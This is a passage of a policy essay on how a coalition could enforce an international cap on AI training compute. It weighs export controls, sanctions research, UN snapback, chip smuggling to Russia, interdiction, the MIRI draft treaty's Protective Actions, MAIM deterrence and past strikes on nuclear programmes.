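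The controls have probably done more to delay a Chinese chip industry than to prevent one. In August 2023 Huawei surprised American officials with a phone whose processor was made in a Chinese factory, using a process that the controls were supposed to put out of reach. China has since bought years' worth of foreign equipment and directed its AI companies towards domestic chips. Critics of the controls, including Nvidia, argue that they created the market for domestic chips by removing foreign competition. The critics have a point, but Beijing had made chip independence a national goal years before 2022, and it seems unlikely to have abandoned that goal if Nvidia had kept selling. Nobody knows how long the delay will last. Bessent's "many years" may be right for the best chips but too long for less advanced chips that are still good enough to use.

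The delay matters for the order in which a coalition acts. Today it can still offer China chips that China can't make, and threaten to withhold equipment that Chinese factories need. Each year of Chinese progress weakens both the offer and the threat. States without a chip industry, by contrast, have no substitute in sight except Chinese chips, which are scarce and which China's own companies want first. If China begins to export them in quantity, the licence requirements for Malaysia or Brazil will lose much of their force, because a government that Washington cuts off could buy from China instead.

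## What economic sanctions can add

A state that already has its chips, makes its own or can buy them elsewhere has little reason to fear a chip embargo. Economic sanctions don't require the coalition to control the hardware, because they threaten other things the state values, such as its export earnings, its banks' access to dollars and its leaders' property abroad. But sanctions work only if the state cares more about trade and money than about the forbidden computing, and if other countries don't replace what the coalition takes away.

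### How sanctions reach past the chips

Under a trade ban, coalition countries stop buying the target's exports or stop selling it goods, including goods unrelated to computing. An asset freeze stops the target's government, companies or officials from using property they hold abroad. In February 2022 the United States, the European Union and their partners froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Coalition governments can also forbid their banks to lend to the target or handle its payments.

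These measures bind only the coalition's own citizens and companies, but secondary sanctions also reach outsiders. Suppose the United States sanctions a company that runs a forbidden cluster. American banks have to drop the company, but a bank in Dubai can still serve it. The United States then warns the Dubai bank that keeping this customer will mean losing its account with a bank in New York. Without that account, the Dubai bank can't readily make dollar payments for anyone. Most banks would give up one customer to keep the rest, whatever their own government thinks of the policy.

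In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain where this power comes from. Networks for payments and data tend to grow around a few hubs, because new users want to join the ones that others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). States have used SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, in both ways. American investigators searched its records for terrorist funds after 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks that the EU had sanctioned. Together with a European oil embargo and American threats against other buyers' banks, this cut Iran's crude exports by more than half in about two years.

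For a compute coalition, the hubs would include dollar payments, the large cloud companies and the few firms that make chip design software. Monitoring payments could also help the coalition find the front companies that buy chips for a sanctioned state.

Secondary sanctions can't deter a firm that doesn't need the sanctioning country's market or financial system. In 2018 the EU forbade its companies to obey renewed American sanctions on Iran, but most of the large ones left Iran anyway because they had more to lose in the United States. Small private refineries in China had no American business to lose, and they kept buying Iranian oil. A trading company set up only to buy chips for a sanctioned government would be just as hard to deter.

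### What the main studies counted

The best-known study is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), which covers 174 cases, from the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War to a threat against Ecuador in 2000. Each case gets two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning side got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. A case counts as a success if the two scores multiply to 9 or more, and about a third of the cases succeeded by this measure.

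Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 successes that an earlier edition claimed among 115 cases, and accepted only five. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, the sanctions or the threat of them came first, and nothing else explained the concession better. In his view, force settled 18 of the 40 cases. In 1948, for example, India sanctioned the princely state of Hyderabad but then conquered it in four days. He judged that the target made no real concession in eight more cases, that six were ordinary trade disputes, and that three were unclear.

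Pape asked whether sanctions worked alone, while Hufbauer and colleagues asked whether they helped. The second question would matter more to a coalition that was prepared to use force as well. Pape may also give force too much credit. He attributes the British and French retreat from Suez in 1956 to a Soviet nuclear threat, but many historians put more weight on American pressure on the pound.

*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers a much larger set of 1,412 cases. Nearly half of them are trade disputes, and 567 are threats that nobody carried out. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) uses 195 cases in which the United States threatened or imposed sanctions over trade barriers, labour standards or environmental rules.

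| Study | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | A good result to which sanctions contributed | About 33 percent |
| Pape | A concession that nothing else explains better | 4 percent |
| Morgan and colleagues, strict definition | The target gives in, at least partly | 27 percent of all cases, 38 percent of those with a known outcome |
| Morgan and colleagues, broad definition | The target gives in or negotiates a settlement | 41 percent of all cases, 56 percent of those with a known outcome |
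| Drezner | A significant concession that the target carries out | 59 percent |

Much of the spread in success rates comes from how success is defined. Morgan and colleagues' two rates differ by 14 to 18 percentage points on the same cases, only because one rate counts negotiated settlements as successes. The definition also matters for compute rules, because a settlement might let a government keep half of its chips.

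Sanctions also work more often when the demand is modest. Hufbauer and colleagues found that they succeeded 51 percent of the time when the goal was modest, such as freeing a political prisoner, and 30 percent of the time otherwise. A demand that Malaysia give up some foreign tenants looks modest, unlike a demand that a great power stop frontier AI development.

They also found that sanctions succeeded 46 percent of the time when the two sides had previously been on cordial terms and 19 percent when they had been hostile. Seven of the nine successes against hostile targets involved military force or the threat of it. Democracies gave in 47 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for autocracies. Excluding the extreme case of Iraq, successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3 percent of its gross national product (GNP), and failed ones cost 1.6 percent.

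These samples end in 2000 and 2005, before most of the financial measures described above. *The Global Sanctions Data Base* has since extended the record to 2022, with 1,325 cases, but scholars still usually quote the success rates from the older samples.

### Why threats may work better than sanctions

A government that believes a threat of sanctions, and would rather concede than suffer them, will concede before anyone imposes them. The governments that are sanctioned are therefore mostly those that doubted the threat or decided they could withstand the sanctions. Drezner argues that scholars who study only imposed sanctions see most of the failures but miss many of the successes. Threats also leave fewer records, since both governments often prefer to keep them private. One list of Russian sanctions in the 1990s had five cases, while Drezner found 39 in the same years, with a higher success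 rate.

Trade, labour and environmental disputes suit his argument because American law sets out formal steps for threatening sanctions in them, so he could find the disputes that ended before sanctions were imposed. The target made a significant concession in 67 percent of the 135 disputes that ended with a threat, compared with 42 percent of the 60 that went on to sanctions.

This comparison somewhat overstates how well threats work, because a threat that failed and led to sanctions is counted in the second group. Of all 195 disputes, 90 (46 percent) ended in a significant concession before the United States imposed anything. In the other 105, the threat alone did not win a significant concession. The United States imposed sanctions in 60 of these, so a rough estimate is that it followed through 57 percent of the time. It imposed none in the remaining 45, though it may have settled for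 a token concession in some of them.

None of these disputes concerned security, and Pape thinks trade disputes are poor evidence about larger political demands. Drezner replies that even if coercion fails more often in security disputes, a target that is going to concede still has reason to do so early. The larger dataset gives him some support. About half of its disputes are not about trade, and Morgan and colleagues count 262 of their 576 successes, or 45 percent, at the threat stage.

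A coalition that wanted to deter illegal training runs could copy the American procedure by publishing the penalties in advance, reviewing each country every year and giving formal warning before imposing a penalty. A government would then know which penalty to expect before it started a training run.

### Whether partners help

Drezner's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* notes that early statistical tests repeatedly found either no link or a negative one between cooperation among sanctioning states and the success of their sanctions. Drezner blamed backsliding: governments join a coalition, their exporters complain, and one after another they relax the rules. An international organisation can slow this down by giving governments a commitment they can cite at home.

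Lisa Martin found in *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) that governments are more likely to join sanctions when the leading state accepts heavy costs itself and when it works through an international institution. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, Britain persuaded its partners in the European Community to ban Argentine imports. The Community was also negotiating its budget and farm prices at the time, which gave Britain other matters to bargain over. Italy and Ireland still dropped the ban within about a month.

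Bapat and Morgan (2009), in *Multilateral versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered*, later found that multilateral sanctions succeed more often than unilateral ones. In the enlarged dataset, the success rates were 51 percent and 31 percent. They also found that how much partners help depends on the number of issues at stake and on whether an institution is involved. If a coalition makes several demands, the target can offer something that satisfies some members and not others.

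The partners may not account for the whole gap, because governments probably join more readily when the target is already isolated or the case against it is strong. In *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013) tested this kind of result more severely by running a regression on every possible combination of 18 factors that scholars had linked to success, 262,143 in all. Only severe costs to the target and the involvement of an international institution reliably predicted success for both threats and imposed sanctions; having several countries on the same side did not.

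An informal group of states that agrees to penalise a state for breaking compute rules may benefit less from having many members than it expects. No organisation yet exists to coordinate such penalties. The UN Security Council can bind every state, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto its decisions, and two of them are the most likely targets of a compute cap.

### Iran and the snapback procedure

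The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a "snapback" procedure that got around the veto in the UN Security Council. Any participant could complain that Iran was seriously breaking its commitments, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to end the sanctions relief, but not to preserve it.

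Britain, France and Germany made the complaint in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*, the Council did not pass a resolution to preserve the sanctions relief, and the sanctions came back on 27 September. At least on paper, the threat was carried out almost perfectly. The sanctions freeze Iranian assets, ban arms deals and restrict the missile programme.

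After the UN sanctions on Iran returned, the EU and Britain restored their own measures within days, and Japan and Turkey froze the assets of listed Iranians. The United States already had most of its sanctions in place. Russia and China say that the procedure used to restore the UN sanctions was invalid and that those sanctions expired for good on 18 October 2025. Both are among the countries whose trade matters most to Iran, since China buys most of its oil and Russia cooperates with it on weapons.

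There is no neutral count for the rest of the world, because Russia and China have also stopped the UN from making one. The Security Council's sanctions committee for Iran has no chair and can't do any work. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reports that the two countries rejected eight candidates for the committee's panel of experts in April. On 17 September 2026, before the panel had started work, they vetoed a one-year extension of its mandate, although 11 of the Council's 15 members voted for it.

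The sanctions have not brought Iran back into compliance either. *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (Massoud, 2026) reports that the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency voted in September to refer Iran to the Security Council. NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* adds that inspectors have been unable to verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. A war followed in 2026, so nobody can isolate the effect of the sanctions.

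A compute treaty like the MIRI draft could include a snapback clause to prevent either the United States or China from vetoing a penalty, but the clause couldn't make a country that opposed the penalty carry it out.

### North Korea without its UN monitors

Sanctions on North Korea hurt for a while and then weakened. After its missile and nuclear tests in 2016 and 2017, the Security Council banned most of its exports and limited its fuel imports, with Russia and China voting in favor. China's recorded imports from North Korea fell by nearly 90 percent in 2018, but North Korea kept its weapons.

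Then Russia invaded Ukraine and needed ammunition, which North Korea could sell. Russia had helped write the sanctions on North Korea, but now it had a reason to break them. A UN panel of experts had been documenting violations for 14 years, and its last report described several by Russia (Kenyon, 2026, *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran*). The panel also noted that Russia had stopped publishing trade data in April 2022, which made the trade harder to measure. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, which ended the panel's work.

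The UN sanctions on North Korea are still legally in force. Eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up their own team to monitor them in October 2024. In its first report, in May 2025, the team estimated that Russia had sent North Korea more than a million barrels of refined oil in about eight months, although the UN limit is half a million a year. So these governments can still find violations. But the team represents only governments that already support the sanctions, and a state that would rather keep trading can dismiss its findings as partisan.

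The UN has no comparable panel for compute, so a coalition would probably have to start with a team like this one. Such a team would at least be hard to abolish, because none of its members is a likely target.

### Chips that still reach Russia

Russia's chip imports show how much can get past a large coalition's export controls. In February and March 2022 more than 30 governments, including those of every leading producer of advanced chips, restricted sales of electronics to Russia. Yet researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics put Russia's semiconductor imports at $2.5 billion in 2022, up from $1.8 billion in 2021. They also found that Russia's imports of goods it uses in weapons were only about 10 percent below their pre-sanctions level in the first ten months of 2023. Many of the chips carried American or European brands and came through traders in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United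 Arab Emirates.

The value of these imports overstates their quantity because the controls, rather like a heavy tax, have raised the price Russia pays for each item. A Bank of Finland study found that Chinese exporters raised their prices to Russia for export-controlled goods by about 87 percent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for other customers.

Threats against foreign banks had more effect than the original controls. In December 2023 the United States said it would penalise any foreign bank that handled payments for Russia's military industry. Chinese and Turkish banks began to delay or refuse Russian payments within weeks, even for legal goods. Traders then moved to smaller banks and longer chains of intermediaries, and some of the business recovered.

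AI chips should be easier to control than the chips in missiles. A missile needs a handful of ordinary chips, which distributors sell by the million, while a training cluster needs thousands of specialised ones from very few makers. Even so, leakage on the Russian scale would defeat a strict cap. At the 2025 price, $2.5 billion would buy about 80,000 H100s, or about 43,000 if smugglers charged 87 percent more. Even the smaller number would be enough for 43 clusters that could each reach the MIRI draft's limit in a month. Both numbers fall short of the 100,000 chips in the frontier project described earlier.

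### Harm that comes after the training run

Sanctions are slow. In Morgan and colleagues' data, cases with a known end lasted 2.4 years on average, and only about half ended within a year. The average excludes ongoing cases, some of them very old. Even optimists expect sanctions to take time. In December 1990, Hufbauer and Schott told the US Congress that sanctions would probably force Iraq out of Kuwait, but that this would take one to two years.

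The training runs described earlier are much shorter, at about one month and five months, so sanctions that the coalition imposes when it discovers one will almost certainly do their damage after the model exists. The target could then keep the model and negotiate to have the sanctions lifted, perhaps by promising not to train another.

The threat of sanctions doesn't have this problem, since a government weighs the whole future loss before it starts, which is another reason to announce penalties early. Sanctions also work better against slow projects than fast ones. A government that wants its own chip industry needs many years of imported machines, materials and foreign currency, so two years of sanctions can do real harm to the plan.

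Hufbauer and colleagues advise governments to impose the full penalty at once, because gradual measures give the target time to adapt. This would shorten the delay, but probably not to weeks. The coalition's members would also have to accept their largest losses at the start, when they may still disagree about the evidence.

Even a prompt penalty may be too small. A target that loses 3.3 percent of its GNP a year, the average in successful cases, for 2.4 years loses about 8 percent of one year's output in total. With the starting values in the earlier compliance formula, the threat of that loss would make the target give up only gains worth less than about 2.4 percent of a year's output. Income from renting out chips could easily fall below that limit, but a government that expects advanced AI to raise its growth for decades, or to decide a war, would value its gain far above the limit.

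### Sanctions on China

Hufbauer and colleagues warn against expecting much from sanctions on large targets that are strong, stable, hostile and autocratic. China fits most of that description. In their median case, the sanctioning side's economy was 105 times the size of the target's, while the American economy is less than twice the size of China's. They found that relative size was a poor predictor of success, but very few of their cases were nearly as evenly matched as the United States and China.

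China can also hurt the coalition, as it did with the rare-earth controls that led Washington to suspend the Affiliates Rule. Broad sanctions would give it many more ways to retaliate, because coalition countries buy Chinese medicines, batteries and machine parts and sell a great deal to Chinese customers. Washington's treatment of Chinese banks reflects this risk. It cut two small banks off from the US financial system, the Bank of Kunlun in 2012 over Iran and the Bank of Dandong in 2017 over North Korea, but spared the large banks that finance most of China's trade. A large Chinese bank can reasonably assume that f, the chance of follow-through, is low in its own case.

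Threats of narrower sanctions are more credible. The coalition could freeze the assets of the company that ran a forbidden project, bar its managers from travelling and keep its products out of coalition markets. These steps would hurt a commercial developer that hopes to sell abroad but would do little to a military laboratory.

### States that depend on coalition markets and cloud services

Most potential targets are countries other than China, such as transit countries or small states that have bought a few thousand chips. These states usually sell much of what they make to coalition countries, borrow from coalition banks and run their offices on coalition software. Many are also on good terms with the United States, and Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions work best against friends, who have more to lose. The threat of sanctions against these states could be strong enough that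 the coalition would seldom have to carry it out.

Cutting off cloud services can also do harm much faster than a trade ban. In July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft cut off the company's email and other services within days, although neither India nor the United States had imposed the sanctions. Nayara went to court, and Microsoft restored the services before the end of the month. If a government's ministries, hospitals and banks all used the same few American providers, a cutoff would cause a similar loss on a much larger scale, well within the time a training run takes.

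Such a threat may be too severe to be credible. Cutting off hospitals would harm people who had nothing to do with the chips, and other governments would take it as a reason to leave American providers. Nayara moved its email to an Indian company. Farrell and Newman expect this reaction, since states that fear a hub have a reason to build alternatives to it. The coalition could instead threaten to suspend only the accounts of the ministry or company responsible, which would be easier to defend. But that ministry could finish its run without email, using chips it owned, open software and its own power supply.

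## Interdiction, sabotage and strikes on data centres

Sanctions act too slowly to stop a training run. A coalition would have to seize the chips in transit or disable the data centre to stop one. Governments have used such methods against nuclear programmes for more than forty years, with mixed results. There has also been a little direct evidence since March 2026 of what weapons do to commercial data centres.

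### Seizing chips on the way

Interdiction is the mildest use of force because it usually happens at sea, in a port or at an airport, away from the target's territory. The closest model is the Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched in 2003 against trade in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and the materials for them. More than 100 governments now support it, but it has no treaty and gives nobody new legal powers, so its members promise only to search suspicious cargo where existing law allows it.

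That limit mattered in December 2002, when Spanish forces stopped the So San, a ship carrying North Korean Scud missiles to Yemen under a load of cement. No law forbade the sale, so the United States let the missiles go on to Yemen. It later made agreements with Panama, Liberia and other countries where shipowners register much of the world's fleet. American officers can now ask these governments for permission to board a suspect ship, and several of the agreements treat a failure to reply within a few hours as consent. The seizure of centrifuge parts bound for Libya in 2003 took even less force, because the ship's German owner agreed to send it to an Italian port.

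AI chips fall outside the initiative, but a coalition could set up a similar one for them. Its export controls would already give officials a reason to seize the cargo in its own ports and airports. Elsewhere, the coalition would need the consent of the country where the ship is registered.

Chips are also easier to move than missiles. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so 1,000 chips in such servers weigh about 16 tonnes, and one large cargo plane could carry several times that. States may not use weapons against civil aircraft in flight, but a coalition could close its airspace to a suspect plane or search it when it landed to refuel. The coalition could do little about a direct flight from China to Russia, or about chips that the target makes itself. Interdiction is therefore most useful against a state that has no chip industry and buys through smugglers, and it works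 only until the chips arrive.

### What the MIRI draft would permit

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, called in *TIME* for an international moratorium on frontier AI, and wrote that its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (cited in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, 2025). Article XII of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues puts this idea into legal form. It would let any member take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. The clause also applies to states that never joined.

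Protective Actions include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chip clusters and military attacks on AI hardware. Except in an emergency, members must first try milder measures, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The clause sets several limits:

- The action must be necessary and proportionate, and members must spare civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".
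- The attacker must publish its reasons, name the activities and equipment it is attacking, and state what would make it stop.
- It may not use the action to take territory, seize resources or change the target's government.
- It must stop once the coalition certifies that the work has ended, once the target verifiably gives up or destroys the hardware, or once the attacker itself decides that the threat has passed.

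The last three limits offer the target some assurance, because it can see from them that the attack has a narrow purpose and how to bring the attack to an end. Members also promise not to retaliate against a Protective Action that meets the rules. This would be a remarkable promise for a state to make about attacks on its own territory, and a state outside the agreement will not have made it.

A member can attack without a prior vote, and the governing council reviews the attack afterwards. Because the United States and China must both agree to the council's decisions, either could block a finding that its own attack was excessive. A companion text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would partly solve this by having a fifteen-member council decide by majority.

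The companion text is harsher in other ways. It presumes that any unauthorised AI development above its limits aims at superintelligence, so a training run just above 10^24 FLOP could justify an attack. A state that wants to leave must give a year's notice and first remove or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. It can still face Protective Actions after leaving. The drafters acknowledge that they are not well versed in international law.

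Scher and colleagues write the threat down, though similar agreements leave it unsaid, because they think a deterrent works better if everyone understands it and is harder to abuse if its rules are written. Their agreement also includes steps to settle disputes between members before anyone attacks. An accused member has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, and must admit inspectors within 24 hours if the council orders an inspection. This is fast enough to interrupt a month-long training run, provided the United States and China agree to order the inspection.

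### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that states will sabotage each other's AI projects with or without a treaty. If one state came close to superintelligence, its rivals would fear that it would either dominate them or lose control of the system and endanger everyone, so they would disable the project rather than wait. Since each state knows this, none should dare to try to build superintelligence. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that has discouraged nuclear war.

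Their escalation ladder runs from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres or power plants, and finally wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI. They expect that cyberattacks would usually be enough. They think no state can protect a very large above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and that a buried one would take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars in total.

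*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a standoff in which states deter each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage would need active effort to stay stable. It recommends that governments tell each other what would provoke an attack, build large data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. It also recommends inspections, so that states don't attack data centres that are only running chatbots.

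MAIM describes great powers restraining each other to prevent a bid for dominance, whereas a coalition acting under Article XII would be upholding a numerical limit, often against a much weaker state. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues believe the two are connected, since they expect states to break any AI treaty that has no threat of force behind it.

### Whether anyone would know when to attack

Hendrycks has proposed a red line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. In *Refining MAIM*, MIRI objects that AI companies are automating their research gradually, so a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Once it had clearly crossed the line, other states might have little time to respond. The relevant abilities may also emerge in a model built for ordinary programming. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney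 contrast this uncertainty with nuclear deterrence, where a missile launch is unmistakable.

The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr made a related objection, which Mazarr later restated in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argued that each side would watch the other's progress anxiously without knowing when it had become dangerous, which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that a rival's progress would be harder to observe than MAIM's proponents admit.

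Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections have automated research taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. If a rival still misunderstood where the line was, they argue, the first mild acts of sabotage would warn it.

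Vague threats can deter, but the power grid is a weak example of this. A rival gains little from blacking out American cities in peacetime but a great deal from better AI, which it can pursue through ordinary commercial work.

A compute cap would solve part of this problem, because everyone would know where the limit was. MIRI recommends setting it at chip factories or large concentrations of chips, well before dangerous abilities appear. But the coalition would still have to find clusters that satellites can easily miss. MIRI also points out that MAIM's plan for inspections is circular, because states are supposed to win access by threatening attacks, but can't tell when to attack without access. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that governments won't accept inspections without a strong reason, and that fear of sabotage would give them one. This may be true of two rivals who both fear attack. But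 a small state can't threaten a coalition in return, so it would be accepting inspections under duress, without getting to inspect the coalition's facilities.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Critics also doubt that sabotage would do more than slow a project down. MIRI points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and return to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's enrichment plant around 2010, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games that MIRI mentions, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects but never stopped them. Few such games have been run, and their results depend on their designers' assumptions.

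Wildeford and Delaney add that a state can rebuild a data centre or move the training elsewhere. According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the most advanced projects depend on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in a few enormous buildings, that most AI companies have poor security, and that powerful states could block the supply of new chips for months or years. They describe sabotage as a temporary measure, meant to give states a few years to develop better ways to check on each other.

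Rehman and his colleagues raise a harder problem. If the only penalty for continuing is the loss of the project, a government that stops voluntarily loses the same thing. Suppose a project costs C, would be worth V if it succeeded, and has a probability p of being stopped by the coalition. Continuing has an expected value of (1 − p) × V − C, and never starting has a value of zero. The threat therefore deters the project only if:

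p > 1 − C/V

p must be above 0.5 if success would be worth twice the project's cost, and above 0.9 if it would be worth ten times the cost. The earlier example put the chance of detection at 0.8 and the chance of follow-through at 0.5, so p can't exceed 0.4 even if every attack succeeds. At that level, the threat would deter only projects worth less than about 1.7 times their cost. To deter a more valuable project, the coalition would have to add a further penalty, such as sanctions or attacks on other targets. MIRI warns that the danger of uncontrolled escalation grows at this point.

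Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might continue its project despite the threat. They say the threat would still be useful, because the state would have to spend money protecting the project, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Both effects are plausible, but neither would stop the training run.

### Whether the target would hit back

The third main objection is that an attack on a data centre could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If China expects such a response, it may prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of attacking, and its threat to attack would not be credible. They suggest that the United States could encourage this belief by promising massive retaliation and making its data centres harder to disable.

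Hendrycks and Khoja say critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the race to superintelligence. They argue that a frightened nuclear power might attack even without MAIM, and that an agreed escalation ladder would at least keep its first step small. They regard a bid for total dominance as the real aggression and sabotage as self-defence, and they expect opinion to change as governments understand what is at stake.

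This argument has some force when the target is a great power close to building superintelligence, but it doesn't apply to enforcing a compute cap. A middle-sized country that trains a model at 10^24 FLOP isn't trying to dominate anyone, and most governments would see a coalition that launched an air strike on it as the aggressor.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates the chance that Chinese sabotage would make the United States back down if it were leading in AI. He thinks there is a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would take action severe enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance of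 all three is only about 25 percent. These are one analyst's judgements, and he notes that the later steps influence the earlier ones, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight.

Some of the critics prefer a strategy that would make force less useful to anyone. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so he would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects while each disperses, hides and protects its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND proposal, also favours greater resilience. If governments take this advice, a coalition that later wants to use force to uphold a compute cap will find the targets harder to locate and destroy.

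### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Israel and the United States have attacked nuclear programmes several times to keep states from getting nuclear weapons. These attacks are the best evidence of what force can do to a technology project, although nuclear equipment differs from chips in important ways.

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Israel said it had prevented Iraq from making plutonium for bombs, but the reactor was poorly suited to that purpose, and French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer describes the attack's effects as mixed. She concludes that it led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, but also forced it to turn to uranium enrichment,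 which was slower.

Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, said that the programme grew from 400 people to 7,000 after the attack, though other Iraqi scientists dispute parts of his account. Iraq also still had uranium fuel that France had delivered before the attack, and in 1990 Iraqi engineers began a crash project to make a weapon from it. By 1991 Iraq was probably within a few years of a bomb. Defeat in the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the effort.

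The second attack worked much better. On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Al Kibar in eastern Syria. American officials later said it held a nearly finished reactor built with North Korean help. Syria denied this, bulldozed the site and put up a new building there. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded the building was very likely a reactor. Nobody has found evidence that Syria built another, so the delay appears to have been permanent. Syria had only one such reactor and depended on a foreign supplier, and the civil war that began in 2011 left it with other priorities. Israel also stayed silent for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, not to retaliate.

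President George W. Bush had refused to bomb Al Kibar himself. His intelligence agencies were confident that it was a reactor but had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. A compute coalition would often have the same problem of knowing what a building contains but not what it is for.

Iran had a far larger programme, spread over several sites, and its fate is still uncertain. Israel began bombing on 13 June 2025 and killed a number of nuclear scientists as well as damaging buildings. On 22 June the United States dropped 14 of its largest conventional bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and fired missiles at a complex near Isfahan. Estimates of the delay conflicted within days:

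| Who made the estimate | Estimated setback to Iran |
|---|---|
| A preliminary report by the US Defense Intelligence Agency | A few months |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | Iran could enrich some uranium again within months |
| The Pentagon, in July 2025 | One to two years, probably closer to two |
| The director of the CIA | Years to rebuild several key sites |
| Israel's Atomic Energy Commission | Many years |

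These estimates differ partly because the people making them were answering different questions. Running a few centrifuges again takes less time than restoring an industry. Some of those people also had a stake in the answer, because Trump had already declared the sites obliterated.

None of the estimates establishes what happened to Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent when the bombing began, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July 2025, and the stock remains unverified. The attacks destroyed a great deal of equipment but also left outsiders knowing much less about what remained.

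On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran retaliated by firing drones and missiles at Gulf states, according to a Reuters report carried by Tuoi Tre News. The second campaign had aims beyond the nuclear programme, so it is poor evidence about how long the effects of a narrow strike last. But it shows that the first campaign had not settled the dispute, and that a state that responds to one attack with restraint may respond very differently to the next.

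The three cases suggest that force works best against a single site that the target can't replace. It works less well when the target has other routes to the same goal and already holds the key material or knowledge.

### What weapons do to a data centre

A large data centre is easier to damage than a buried enrichment plant because it is an ordinary building full of delicate electronics that need constant power and cooling. On 1 March 2026, during the new war, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

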